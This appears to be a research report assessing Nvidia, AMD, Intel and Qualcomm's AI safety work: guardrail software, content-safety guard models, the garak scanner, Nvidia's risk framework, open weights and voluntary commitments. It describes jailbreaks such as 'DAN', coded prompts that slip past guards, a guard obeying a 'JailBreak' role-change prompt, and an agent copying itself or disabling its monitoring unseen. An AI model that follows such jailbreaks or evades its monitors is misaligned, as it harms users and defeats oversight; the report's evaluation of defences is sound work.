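The free tools help developers who already want a safe product, mainly by protecting chatbots and agents against everyday misuse. Nvidia gives away the most: software that runs checks around a model, small models that detect harmful text or images, and a scanner that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. In independent tests, Nvidia's harm-detection model missed many attacks, and the scanner often misclassified the replies it collected. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have released smaller tools for narrower problems. None of this work deals directly with loss of control.

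### How NeMo Guardrails handles one request

NeMo Guardrails is a free software library that runs checks between an application's users and its language model. Nvidia calls each check a "rail", and its *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* divides them into five stages. Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant, "Send £500 to my sister and tell me the fee."

1. **Input.** Input rails read the message before the model does. They can pass it, reject it or change it, for example by masking an account number.
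2. **Retrieval.** The application looks up the bank's table of fees. Retrieval rails can discard a passage or hide private data in it before the model receives it.
3. **Dialog.** Dialog rails keep the conversation on a path the developer has written, such as asking the customer to confirm the sister's details before any payment.
4. **Execution.** The assistant asks to use the payment system. Execution rails decide whether it may, and check the amount, the payee and the result.
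5. **Output.** Output rails check the draft reply and can edit or block it before the customer sees it.

The developer decides which rails to use. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output rails as the most common. If the developer configures no rails, the library forwards requests to the model, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*. Installing the library therefore adds no protection on its own.

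Some rules are much harder to get round than others. A rail that blocks payments above £1,000 checks a number, so the customer's wording won't change the result. A rail that screens for harmful messages has to interpret language, so an attacker can keep rephrasing a message until it gets through. This makes execution rails the most valuable part of the library for agents that can spend money or delete files, although developers use them less than the checks on text.

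Other companies have adopted the library. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that lets developers define rails once, apply them to all of an agent's tools, and test a message against them without asking the model for a reply. Adoption by a large software company suggests the library is useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks the rails stop.

### Nvidia's content-safety models

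A rail that judges language often uses a guard model, a small AI model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Nvidia's newest guard model is Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Singh, Doshi and colleagues explain in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) that they built it from Gemma 3-4B, an open Google model with four billion parameters, so it is small enough to run on modest hardware.

The guard can read a user's message, one accompanying image and the assistant's reply. It labels the message and the reply separately and can list the kinds of harm it found, such as fraud, malware or unauthorised advice. A developer can also give it a policy in plain words, so a bank could have it flag investment advice that another company would allow. It can explain its reasoning, but this takes longer and does not consistently make its labels more accurate.

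Nvidia has also released most of the training data, which covers 12 languages. It includes photographs labelled by Nvidia's staff, harmless charts and documents to reduce false alarms, and artificial examples of rare harms and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Other developers can use the data to train their own guards. Singh and colleagues warn that attackers could also use it to work out what a guard will miss.

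Nvidia keeps this line of models up to date. In November 2025 it released a guard that explains its reasoning, and in March 2026 it released one that reads images. Version 3.5 then combined the two abilities. Nvidia also uses similar filters on its own models. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a moderation classifier removed unsafe replies from part of that model's training data.

In Nvidia's own tests, the guard's main advantage was with images. Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flagged. A perfect score is 1.

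| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with images (F1) | 0.81 | 0.68 (Gemma 3-4B) |
| Harmful text prompts (F1) | 0.85 | 0.89 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Harmful text replies (F1) | 0.83 | 0.86 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Harmful prompts in many languages (F1) | 0.854 | 0.853 (Qwen3Guard) |
| False alarms on harmless images | 3.0% | 2.6% (Llama Guard 4) |

The best rival on images was the general-purpose model that Nvidia built the guard from. On English-language text benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was better. The 3% false-alarm rate is an average over three sets of images, and most errors came from scanned pages and forms, which can look like private records. Banks and insurers routinely handle such documents, so their false-alarm rate could be much higher.

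### Independent tests of a Nvidia guard

Two outside studies tested an earlier Nvidia guard, a text-only model with eight billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 935 prompts they should have refused and 510 harmless ones. Nvidia's guard caught 44.8% of the harmful prompts and passed 89.8% of the harmless ones. The best guard overall, Qwen3Guard, caught 82% and passed 91.2%.

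Because harmful messages are rare in most products, most of the messages Nvidia's guard stopped would be harmless. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages a day and 1% are harmful. At the rates Young measured, the guard would catch 448 harmful messages and miss 552. It would also stop about 10,100 harmless ones, so only about one in 24 of the messages it stopped would be harmful. A developer could reduce these false alarms by making the guard less strict, but it would then miss more attacks.

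Every guard model that Young tested on both public and new prompts did worse on the new ones. Nvidia's model got 64.8% right on prompts from public collections and 24.1% right on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard fell further, from 91% to 33.8%. The public prompts may have been in the models' training data, or the models may have learned to recognise only familiar kinds of attack.

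But some of Young's new "attacks" look harmless. One is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a guard is arguably right to allow it. The 24.1% therefore partly reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. It also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points because there were so few prompts.

Nvidia's guard also sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it, which Young counted in 13.6% of its responses. In one case, a prompt told it to become an unrestricted model called "JailBreak", and it complied. An application that accepts only a "safe" or "unsafe" label could discard such answers, so users need not see harmful text. The application would still lack a verdict, and the developer has to make sure it doesn't reply without one.

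*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts, final replies and reasoning traces, the working that many current models write out before they answer. A trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the final reply is a refusal. Some prompts were encoded, for example with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.

| What the guard judged | Nvidia's guard (F1) | Best guard (F1) | Nvidia's guard on coded attacks (F1) |
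|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 86% | 91% | 29% |
| Reasoning traces | 78% | 84% | 6% |
| Final replies | 81% | 86% | 8% |

Nvidia's guard came eighth of 18 on prompts and fifth on reasoning traces. It missed harmful content much more often than it blocked safe content. The coded attacks got past nearly every guard, and the best score on coded prompts was 55%. A capable model can decode a message that its much smaller guard cannot, so a developer may do better to reject or decode such text before it reaches the guard.

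Nvidia's guard has an F1 score of about 60% when calculated from Young's figures, compared with 86% for prompts in Wu and colleagues' test. The studies used different prompts and decided which were harmful in different ways, with Wu and colleagues relying mainly on a vote among three AI models. Young's software also could not always interpret the guard's answers. No single figure describes how good the guard is, so developers need to test it on messages from their own users. Neither study covers Nemotron 3.5, and the scores given above for that model are Nvidia's own.

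### How garak scans a model

Guards try to stop attacks while a product is running. Nvidia's scanner, garak, attacks the product in advance so that the developer can fix what it finds. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to the scanners that security teams use to find weak points in a computer network. It has four main parts:

- A **generator** connects the scanner to the model or application under test.
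- A **probe** sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure.
- A **buff** can alter those prompts, for example by translating or encoding them.
- A **detector** examines each reply and decides whether the failure occurred.

Version 0.18.0, current in December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Some try jailbreaks or prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model will read. Others check whether the model repeats private training data or recommends software packages that do not exist. Newer probes attack agents and models that accept images or sound.

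Detection is harder. Many detectors search for fixed words. The detector for one well-known jailbreak, which tells the model to act as "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), looks for strings such as "DAN" and "successfully jailbroken". It could flag a refusal that mentions DAN and miss a harmful answer that avoids those words. Other detectors use trained classifiers, which can handle more varied wording but also make mistakes.

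### What a 12% failure rate shows

Suppose a developer runs a probe with 100 jailbreak prompts. The scanner collects five replies to each by default, for a total of 500. If the detector flags 60 of the 500 replies, the scanner reports a failure rate of 12%.

The developer now has 60 replies to read. The scanner saves each one with the prompt that produced it. This list is more useful than the percentage because if one reply contains working instructions for a serious crime, the model has a fault that needs fixing, whatever the overall rate.

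The share of real attacks that succeed could differ from 12%, because attackers choose their prompts and reuse the ones that work. The 60 failures could come from 12 prompts that worked in all five tries, which would suggest a few specific weaknesses that the developer might be able to fix. They could also come from 60 prompts that each worked once in five tries, which would suggest that the model's refusals are unreliable in general.

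Chance also affects the measured failure rate. If the 500 replies were independent, the 95% range for the rate would be about 9% to 15%. If all five replies to each prompt turned out the same way, the scan would effectively contain only 100 observations, and the range would widen to about 6% to 18%.

Detector mistakes can affect a scan's results much more than chance does. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues ran 25 categories of garak's attacks on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They judged each reply twice, once with garak's default detector and once with a large language model. The two judgments differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

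To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues asked another language model to check the replies in those 22 categories. That model agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200. If its answers are taken as correct, the default detectors were right 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%.

In the example, 72% accuracy would mean that 140 of the 500 verdicts were wrong. The detector flagged only 60 replies, so at most 60 of the errors could be false alarms, and at least 80 must be successful attacks that it missed. The true number of successful attacks would therefore be between 80 and 200, a failure rate of 16% to 40% rather than the reported 12%.

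That calculation uses an average, but the detectors' accuracy varied widely. For one probe, which tries to draw out confident false answers to very hard questions, the default detector was 99% accurate, so a 12% result there would mean a true rate of 11% to 13%. For another, which checks whether a model goes along with misleading claims, the default detector was right only 2% of the time. Erez and colleagues used version 0.13.2, so some of these detectors may have improved since.

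Replacing every default detector with the language model improved the judging and added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only the weakest detectors gave slightly better results than replacing them all, because the simple detectors were more accurate than the model in four categories. An earlier comparison of four scanners by some of the same Fujitsu researchers, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), found that garak had the widest range of attacks but misjudged up to 37% of successful ones.

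Other tools have the same difficulty. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge, while human reviewers put it at 4% to 5%. The judges agreed on nearly 90% of the replies but disagreed on most of the attacks that humans counted as successful.

Derczynski and colleagues think it would be pointless to use the scanner's results as a benchmark. They designed it to find problems for people to investigate, and they warn that fixed prompts become less effective as developers train models to resist them. A low failure rate on an old probe may therefore show only that the model was trained on those prompts.

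Comparing two scans of the same product is more reliable. The developer could add NeMo Guardrails and repeat the 500 attempts. If the number of flagged replies fell from 60 to 15, the guardrails probably helped, because both scans used the same detector. The developer would still need to read some of the replies, since a detector that searches for words can misclassify refusals phrased in a new way.

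### Deepfakes, photographs and open models

Intel, Qualcomm and AMD have worked on other problems. In November 2022, Intel announced FakeCatcher, a detector of faked videos that looks for the tiny changes in skin colour that occur as blood flows through a real face. Intel put its accuracy at 96%. When BBC News tried it in 2023, it caught most of the fakes but also labelled several genuine videos as fake. A news organisation that relied on it could discard real evidence, and makers of fakes can try to imitate the colour changes.

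Intel has also released explainability tools, which estimate how much each part of an input affected a model's answer. A hospital could use one to check whether a model that reads X-rays was responding to the lung or to a label in the corner of the image. These tools help with failures in ordinary use, but they are quite different from interpretability research on the most advanced models, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally and whether they reveal its aims.

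Qualcomm addresses faked images by helping people prove that a photograph is real. In October 2023 it announced that its Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip would support Content Credentials, a standard for recording where a picture came from. The phone digitally signs a photograph when the camera takes it, and anyone can later check whether the file has changed.

Photo signing works only if phone makers turn the feature on and websites keep the signature when they process an upload. A missing signature doesn't show that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs don't have one. Someone could also get a valid signature for a faked picture by photographing it on a screen.

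AMD has contributed mainly by publishing the parameters and training details of small language models that it trained on its own accelerators. These include a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo in 2024 and the three-billion-parameter Instella in 2025. Researchers can use such models to trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it, which they can't do when a developer keeps the data secret. But AMD released the models largely to show that its chips and software can train them, and results from models this small may not hold for the most advanced ones.

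### Shared benchmarks and coalitions

All four firms belong to MLCommons, an industry body best known for measuring the speed of AI chips. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests chatbots with thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and advice on weapons. Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm were among the first participants in the group that designed it. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, which addresses one weakness of garak, whose fixed prompts go stale. AILuminate shares garak's other weakness, because it also relies on automated judges to score the replies.

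Intel and Nvidia were also founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, which began in July 2024 and includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The coalition writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, for example by checking where a model and its software came from. This guidance is useful against theft and tampering, and a firm that sells hardware to every large developer is well placed to help.

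All four firms joined the US government's AI safety consortium when the Commerce Department set it up in February 2024, along with more than 200 other organisations. Membership is weak evidence of effort, because the list does not show what each member did. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to MLCommons and the coalition, because they mostly publish joint work. A firm could show its contribution by reporting how many engineers it assigned, what data it provided and which tests it wrote.

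### What the research covers

Five papers by Nvidia researchers give some idea of the company's priorities, though the sample is small. They describe the tools discussed above: NeMo Guardrails (2023), garak (2024), the Aegis safety data set (2024), its second version (2025) and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026). Four are about controlling or moderating a model's inputs and outputs, and one is about testing a model's security. None is mainly about interpretability, dangerous capabilities or alignment (in the sense of making a model's aims match its developer's).

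The five papers were chosen because they describe safety tools, so they don't represent everything Nvidia publishes and can't be used to compare it with the other three firms. A fair comparison would include every paper each firm published over the same few years, sorted by subject, with separate counts for security, robustness and efficiency. It would also need a rule for papers written jointly with universities, since a firm may have supplied only one of ten authors.

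The scanner's own contents suggest a similar emphasis. Nvidia's guide to garak lists 26 groups of probes as examples:

| What the probes look for | Groups |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 |
| Leaks of private data or hidden instructions | 4 |
| Harmful content | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 |
| False information | 3 |
| Attacks on other software | 3 |
| Weaknesses in agents, images and sound | 3 |

Most of these tests check whether someone can make a model misbehave, but they don't measure how much harm it could do. One group, for instance, prompts the model for malware and records whether it complies. A weak model that writes useless code and a strong one that writes a working attack could get the same score. Testing for dangerous capabilities means giving the model a realistic task, such as breaking into a practice network, and seeing how far it gets.

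### Which risks the tools reach

The tools help most with failures in ordinary use and with casual misuse by people who don't run the product themselves. A bank can use them to stop its AI assistant from inventing a fee or paying the wrong person, and a chatbot company can block many requests for harmful material. These problems are common, and free tools help small companies without safety teams deal with them.

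Determined misuse is harder to stop. An attacker can use codes or unfamiliar wording, which defeated most of the guards in the tests. Guards also offer no protection when someone runs an open-weight model, including one of Nvidia's, without them.

The scanner can help against theft by showing whether a model leaks private data or its hidden instructions. It does not address the theft of parameters, where confidential computing is more relevant. Derczynski and colleagues also leave out weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls, which a thief may find easier to exploit than the model.

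The firms' research and tools help least with loss of control. Execution rails can limit what an agent does even if it has aims its developer did not intend, provided it cannot change the rails or use its tools without going through them. A guard that reads reasoning traces might also detect an agent planning something forbidden. But Wu and colleagues tested whether guards detect harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for crime. An agent planning to copy itself to another server or switch off its monitoring might write nothing that such a guard would flag.

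## Does Nvidia meet the standards set for developers of advanced AI?

Nvidia, which develops the open-weight Nemotron models, meets the standards for publishing a safety framework but not those for setting limits in advance. Its models still trail the strongest ones, so the lack of limits is less dangerous now than it would be if Nvidia caught up.

### The Nemotron models

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a guide to the Nemotron family updated in August 2026, describes models meant to run agents for hours at a time. The main models use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes them cheaper to run.

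| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Nvidia's own |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Nvidia's own |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |

Ultra is the largest model. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that it had the highest score of any American open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It scored 47.7, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The best closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, score higher still.

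The gap may narrow. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" on agentic tasks. It is also working on a Nemotron 4 model with a trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026).

### How Nvidia decides who must approve a model

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), written by four Nvidia employees, sets out the company's safety framework. In a preliminary assessment, each model receives a risk level from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

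A model built for a single industry rates 1, one that generates text rates 2, one with "a wide variety of distinct capabilities" rates 4, and one with a wide variety of undefined capabilities rates 5. Nvidia does not limit Ultra to one industry, so it rates above 1. On autonomy, a model that only answers requests rates 1, an autonomous agent under human oversight rates 4, and one that acts without its user's approval rates 5. Nvidia built Ultra to plan long tasks and direct other agents, so it belongs at level 4 or 5.

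The choice between levels 4 and 5 determines who approves the release. Both require a detailed risk assessment. At level 4 the head of the business unit approves it, and that person may have a commercial interest in the release. At level 5 an "independent committee" approves it, and the example given is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, which may be independent of the product team but is still part of Nvidia.

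Simkin and colleagues put frontier models at level 5, but define them as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They say Nvidia is not developing any. Under this definition, a model can be almost as dangerous as the world's best and still not count as frontier. Nvidia's August guide nevertheless lists Ultra's purpose as "frontier reasoning". Under the published criteria, Nvidia could treat Ultra as level 4, though a cautious reading would put it at level 5.

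### The hazard score

The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64, using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. Higher numbers are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect gets a higher detectability score.

Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that spreads disinformation when a user sends it a hostile prompt. They score this hazard at 49 before any safeguards and 5 afterwards. The formula cannot produce 49. The nearest possible score is 48, which would result from these ratings:

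| Term | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 1 | Block toxic prompts |
| Duration | 2 | 2 | None |
| Speed of onset | 2 | 0.5 | Limit how often users can send requests |
| Detectability | 2 | 1 | Add a hidden watermark to the output |
| Predictability | 1 | 1 | None |
| **Score** | **4 × 4 × 3 = 48** | **1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5** | |

Most of the improvement depends on the assumption that the prompt filter makes a highly probable event very improbable. This is optimistic, because an earlier Nvidia guard missed more than half of the harmful prompts in Young's tests. If the filter reduced the frequency only from 4 to 3, the final score would be 15.

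All three safeguards also depend on Nvidia or a careful customer running the model. Someone who downloads Ultra can run it without the filter, the request limit or the watermark, and the score goes back to 48. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. Nvidia releases most of its language models for download, so the score before safeguards is more relevant.

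A more basic fault is that the formula ignores how many people a hazard would hurt. It measures severity only by how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. A very improbable catastrophe that was permanent, instantaneous, random and impossible to detect in advance would score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, a third of the score for disinformation. A product team that dealt with the highest scores first could leave the worst outcomes until last.

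Simkin and colleagues name four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. They do not list loss of control, although a model's autonomy can raise its risk level.

### What the framework leaves open

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Nvidia among 12 developers with published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

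Regulators in those industries often set a limit before anyone knows the result of a test. A nuclear plant, for instance, has a maximum permitted dose of radiation, and its operator must act when a reading exceeds it. Nvidia's framework, by contrast, gives no hazard score at which the company would refuse to release a model, and no test result that would stop development. It does allow the company to pause development "when necessary" and gives risk teams authority to intervene in launches, but it leaves those teams to judge when to use that authority.

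Nvidia also plans extra measures for a model that shows frontier capabilities before release. It would at first let only essential staff access the parameters, and would limit how freely users can retrain the model with Nvidia's own software. These measures help prevent theft and misuse while Nvidia holds the only copy, but not after it publishes the parameters, because people can then retrain the model with other companies' software.

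The framework dates from August 2025, before any of the Nemotron 3 models. Simkin and colleagues promised regular reviews, and Nemotron 3 Ultra alone would be a good reason to conduct one. A revision could drop the definition that exempts every model behind the leader, and state which results would lead Nvidia to keep a model's parameters private.

### What Nvidia reports about dangerous abilities

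Simkin and colleagues recommend WMDP, a test that uses questions about hazardous knowledge to estimate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They say that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, so developers may have to adapt other benchmarks. For security, they rank garak among the highest-priority assessments before release, though it does not test for dangerous abilities.

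Nvidia mostly promotes results that measure how useful its models are. Its model card for Ultra reports 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, and 56.4% on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. The company's August guide discusses about 30 benchmarks on subjects such as coding, science questions, long documents and speech. None of them tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or evade human control.

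A guide to capability scores need not include every safety test, so Nvidia may have run tests that the guide leaves out. But skill at repairing software often carries over to attacking it, so a rising repair score is a reason to publish a measure of attack skill too. For each new model, Nvidia could report how often the model completed realistic attacks on a practice network, how much it helped novices plan dangerous laboratory work, and whether it tried to disable its own monitoring.

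Nvidia's newest safety project, Model Risk Bench, could help with this. Announced with the Nemotron 4 plans, it combines shared definitions of risk, evaluation methods and further training to correct faults. Nvidia built it partly on joint research with Microsoft, according to 凤凰网's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026). Cisco contributed tools for code security and for tracing where a model came from. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is developing monitors with Nvidia that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This work is closer to research on loss of control than any of Nvidia's established safety tools.

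### Open weights and removable safeguards

Goodfire's monitors also illustrate the best argument for open weights. A researcher who can reach a model only through a company's online service sees its answers but not its activations. With the parameters, anyone can measure the activations, change them and repeat the experiment on the same model. NVIDIA's *Is it possible to audit a model for vulnerabilities* similarly argues that open weights let auditors see more than a closed service does.

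Jensen Huang argued for open weights in his first post on X in July 2026 and shared a letter signed by 25 companies. The signers included Microsoft, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Huang wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

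Nvidia's data are less open than its parameters. The licence for its main collections of pretraining text permits users only to train their own AI systems internally, and either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. A researcher who wanted to search the text for dangerous biology, without training a model on it, would apparently need separate permission. Most of the data Nvidia uses for later stages of training have a much less restrictive licence.

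The objection to open weights is that a little cheap retraining can remove a model's safeguards, as in the experiment Gomes cites. Nvidia also can't recall a model after discovering a fault. The August guide puts downloads of the 50 most popular Nemotron repositories at around 19 million in 30 days, though many are probably repeat downloads by the same users. Other companies also host copies. Unsloth, for example, hosts *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a converted version of a newer Nvidia model. Simkin and colleagues list removing a model from the market as a last resort, but removal would stop only new downloads from Nvidia.

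Licence terms offer little protection. Simkin and colleagues suggest that they forbid dangerous applications, but Nvidia has since moved Ultra to OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that puts no restrictions on the model's outputs. Criminals would ignore a prohibition, so the change matters mostly for legitimate companies whose products carry risks they have not thought through.

For now, the benefits of releasing Nemotron probably outweigh the added danger, because anyone seeking a more capable open model can already download Kimi K2.6. But if a future Nemotron becomes the strongest open-weight model, its release will give attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and Nvidia will need to test for dangerous abilities before it publishes the parameters.

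### Three sets of voluntary commitments

Nvidia made its first major safety commitments in September 2023, when it joined seven other companies in an agreement with the Biden White House. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names the others as Adobe, IBM, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their commitments included having people inside and outside each company test its systems before release, and developing ways to identify AI-generated content. Nvidia's framework describes attacks by expert testers but does not promise that any of the testers will come from outside the company. It encourages other developers to add visible watermarks, though Nvidia does not build them into its own foundation models.

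The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Nvidia joined after the 16 original signers. Signers agreed to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nvidia has published a framework, but the risk levels in it determine who approves a model and do not define an intolerable risk, so the company has not fully met the central commitment.

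On 29 September 2026, Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

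The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) adds a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The January dates also cover reviews by company boards, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

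It is too early to judge whether Nvidia has complied, because neither deadline has passed. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

An outside audit could still improve on Nvidia's current process, in which its own managers or committee approve a release. The audit's value would depend largely on whether the auditor could test models before Nvidia published their parameters, and whether outsiders could read the findings. An auditor who tested an open-weight model after its release could identify its dangers, but Nvidia could no longer withdraw it.

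AMD, Intel and Qualcomm did not join the 2023 White House commitments, the original Seoul group or the Accord, and none of them is on METR's list. Fewer such commitments are relevant to them because they do not train models near the size of Ultra. The Accord's safety teams and auditors are to monitor AI models, so even Nvidia, which signed it, takes on no new duty to check who buys its chips.

### State laws on frontier developers

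California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises compulsory. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The law's full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers.

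Nvidia easily passes the revenue test, but Ultra almost certainly falls below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. With 55 billion active parameters, Ultra would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Nvidia has published a little over 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Even if Ultra trained on several times that amount, and later training added to the total, it would probably stay well below the threshold.

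A trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 could also stay below the threshold. If a tenth of its parameters were active, as in Ultra, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach it. Ultra would reach the European Union's much lower threshold of 10^25 operations with about 30 trillion tokens.

The small language models AMD has released are far below California's threshold, and nothing Intel or Qualcomm has released comes near it. Selling chips does not make a firm a frontier developer under the law, however large its customers' training runs are. All four firms therefore probably fall outside the law's main duties for now, and Nvidia's obligations as a developer of advanced models are still mostly ones it has chosen to accept.

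## Do the firms act on their principles when it costs them?

The firms have seldom had to choose between their stated principles and their income, because selling widely, making chips that only their owners control and leaving safety judgements to whoever builds the product all help a chip firm sell more chips. Nvidia's changing position on chip tracking is the best-documented test. In May 2025 the company denied that there was evidence of smuggling, and by December 2026 it was making some customers run tracking software. It usually changed its position when officials or legislators were pressing it, but it never accepted a remote off switch.

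### What the firms earn, and from whom

About 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

China now contributes little of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter and assumes that none of it will come from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In May 2025 Huang said that China's AI market would be worth about $50 billion within two or three years, an amount that Nvidia now takes in every six weeks or less.

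A few large buyers matter far more to Nvidia than China does. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 44% between them, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Direct customers can be server makers, so these figures do not show who ended up using the chips. The smallest of the three shares was still about six times China's 2% in the latest quarter. A safety measure that drove away one of these buyers would cost Nvidia much more than giving up its remaining Chinese sales.

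The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia in the October quarter. Its other data-centre customers, which include neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Stricter screening of foreign neoclouds therefore affects a fast-growing part of Nvidia's business. The screening costs Nvidia little for now, because it can sell a chip it refuses to one buyer to another who is waiting.

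If demand fell, Nvidia could quickly find it much harder to turn away a customer with cash, even one it had doubts about, because it would still owe its suppliers much of the money it has promised them. Its supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total equals nine months of revenue at the forecast rate.

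The other three firms have relied on China more than Nvidia does now. In 2024, China provided about a quarter of AMD's revenue and nearly 30% of Intel's, and Chinese companies provided close to half of Qualcomm's. Most of that money came from processors for PCs, servers and phones, which the AI chip controls mostly don't cover. But Beijing could restrict those sales in retaliation if one of the firms angered it over AI.

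### Investments in customers and rivals

Nvidia also owns part of the companies that buy its chips. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. They never carried out that plan, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. In November 2025 Nvidia had also promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips.

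With these investments, Nvidia has two reasons to want OpenAI and Anthropic to train larger models and release them quickly, because it sells them chips and owns shares in them. Nvidia has announced no safety conditions on either investment. That fits its view that developers should manage the dangers of their own models, but an investor of this size could ask for such conditions.

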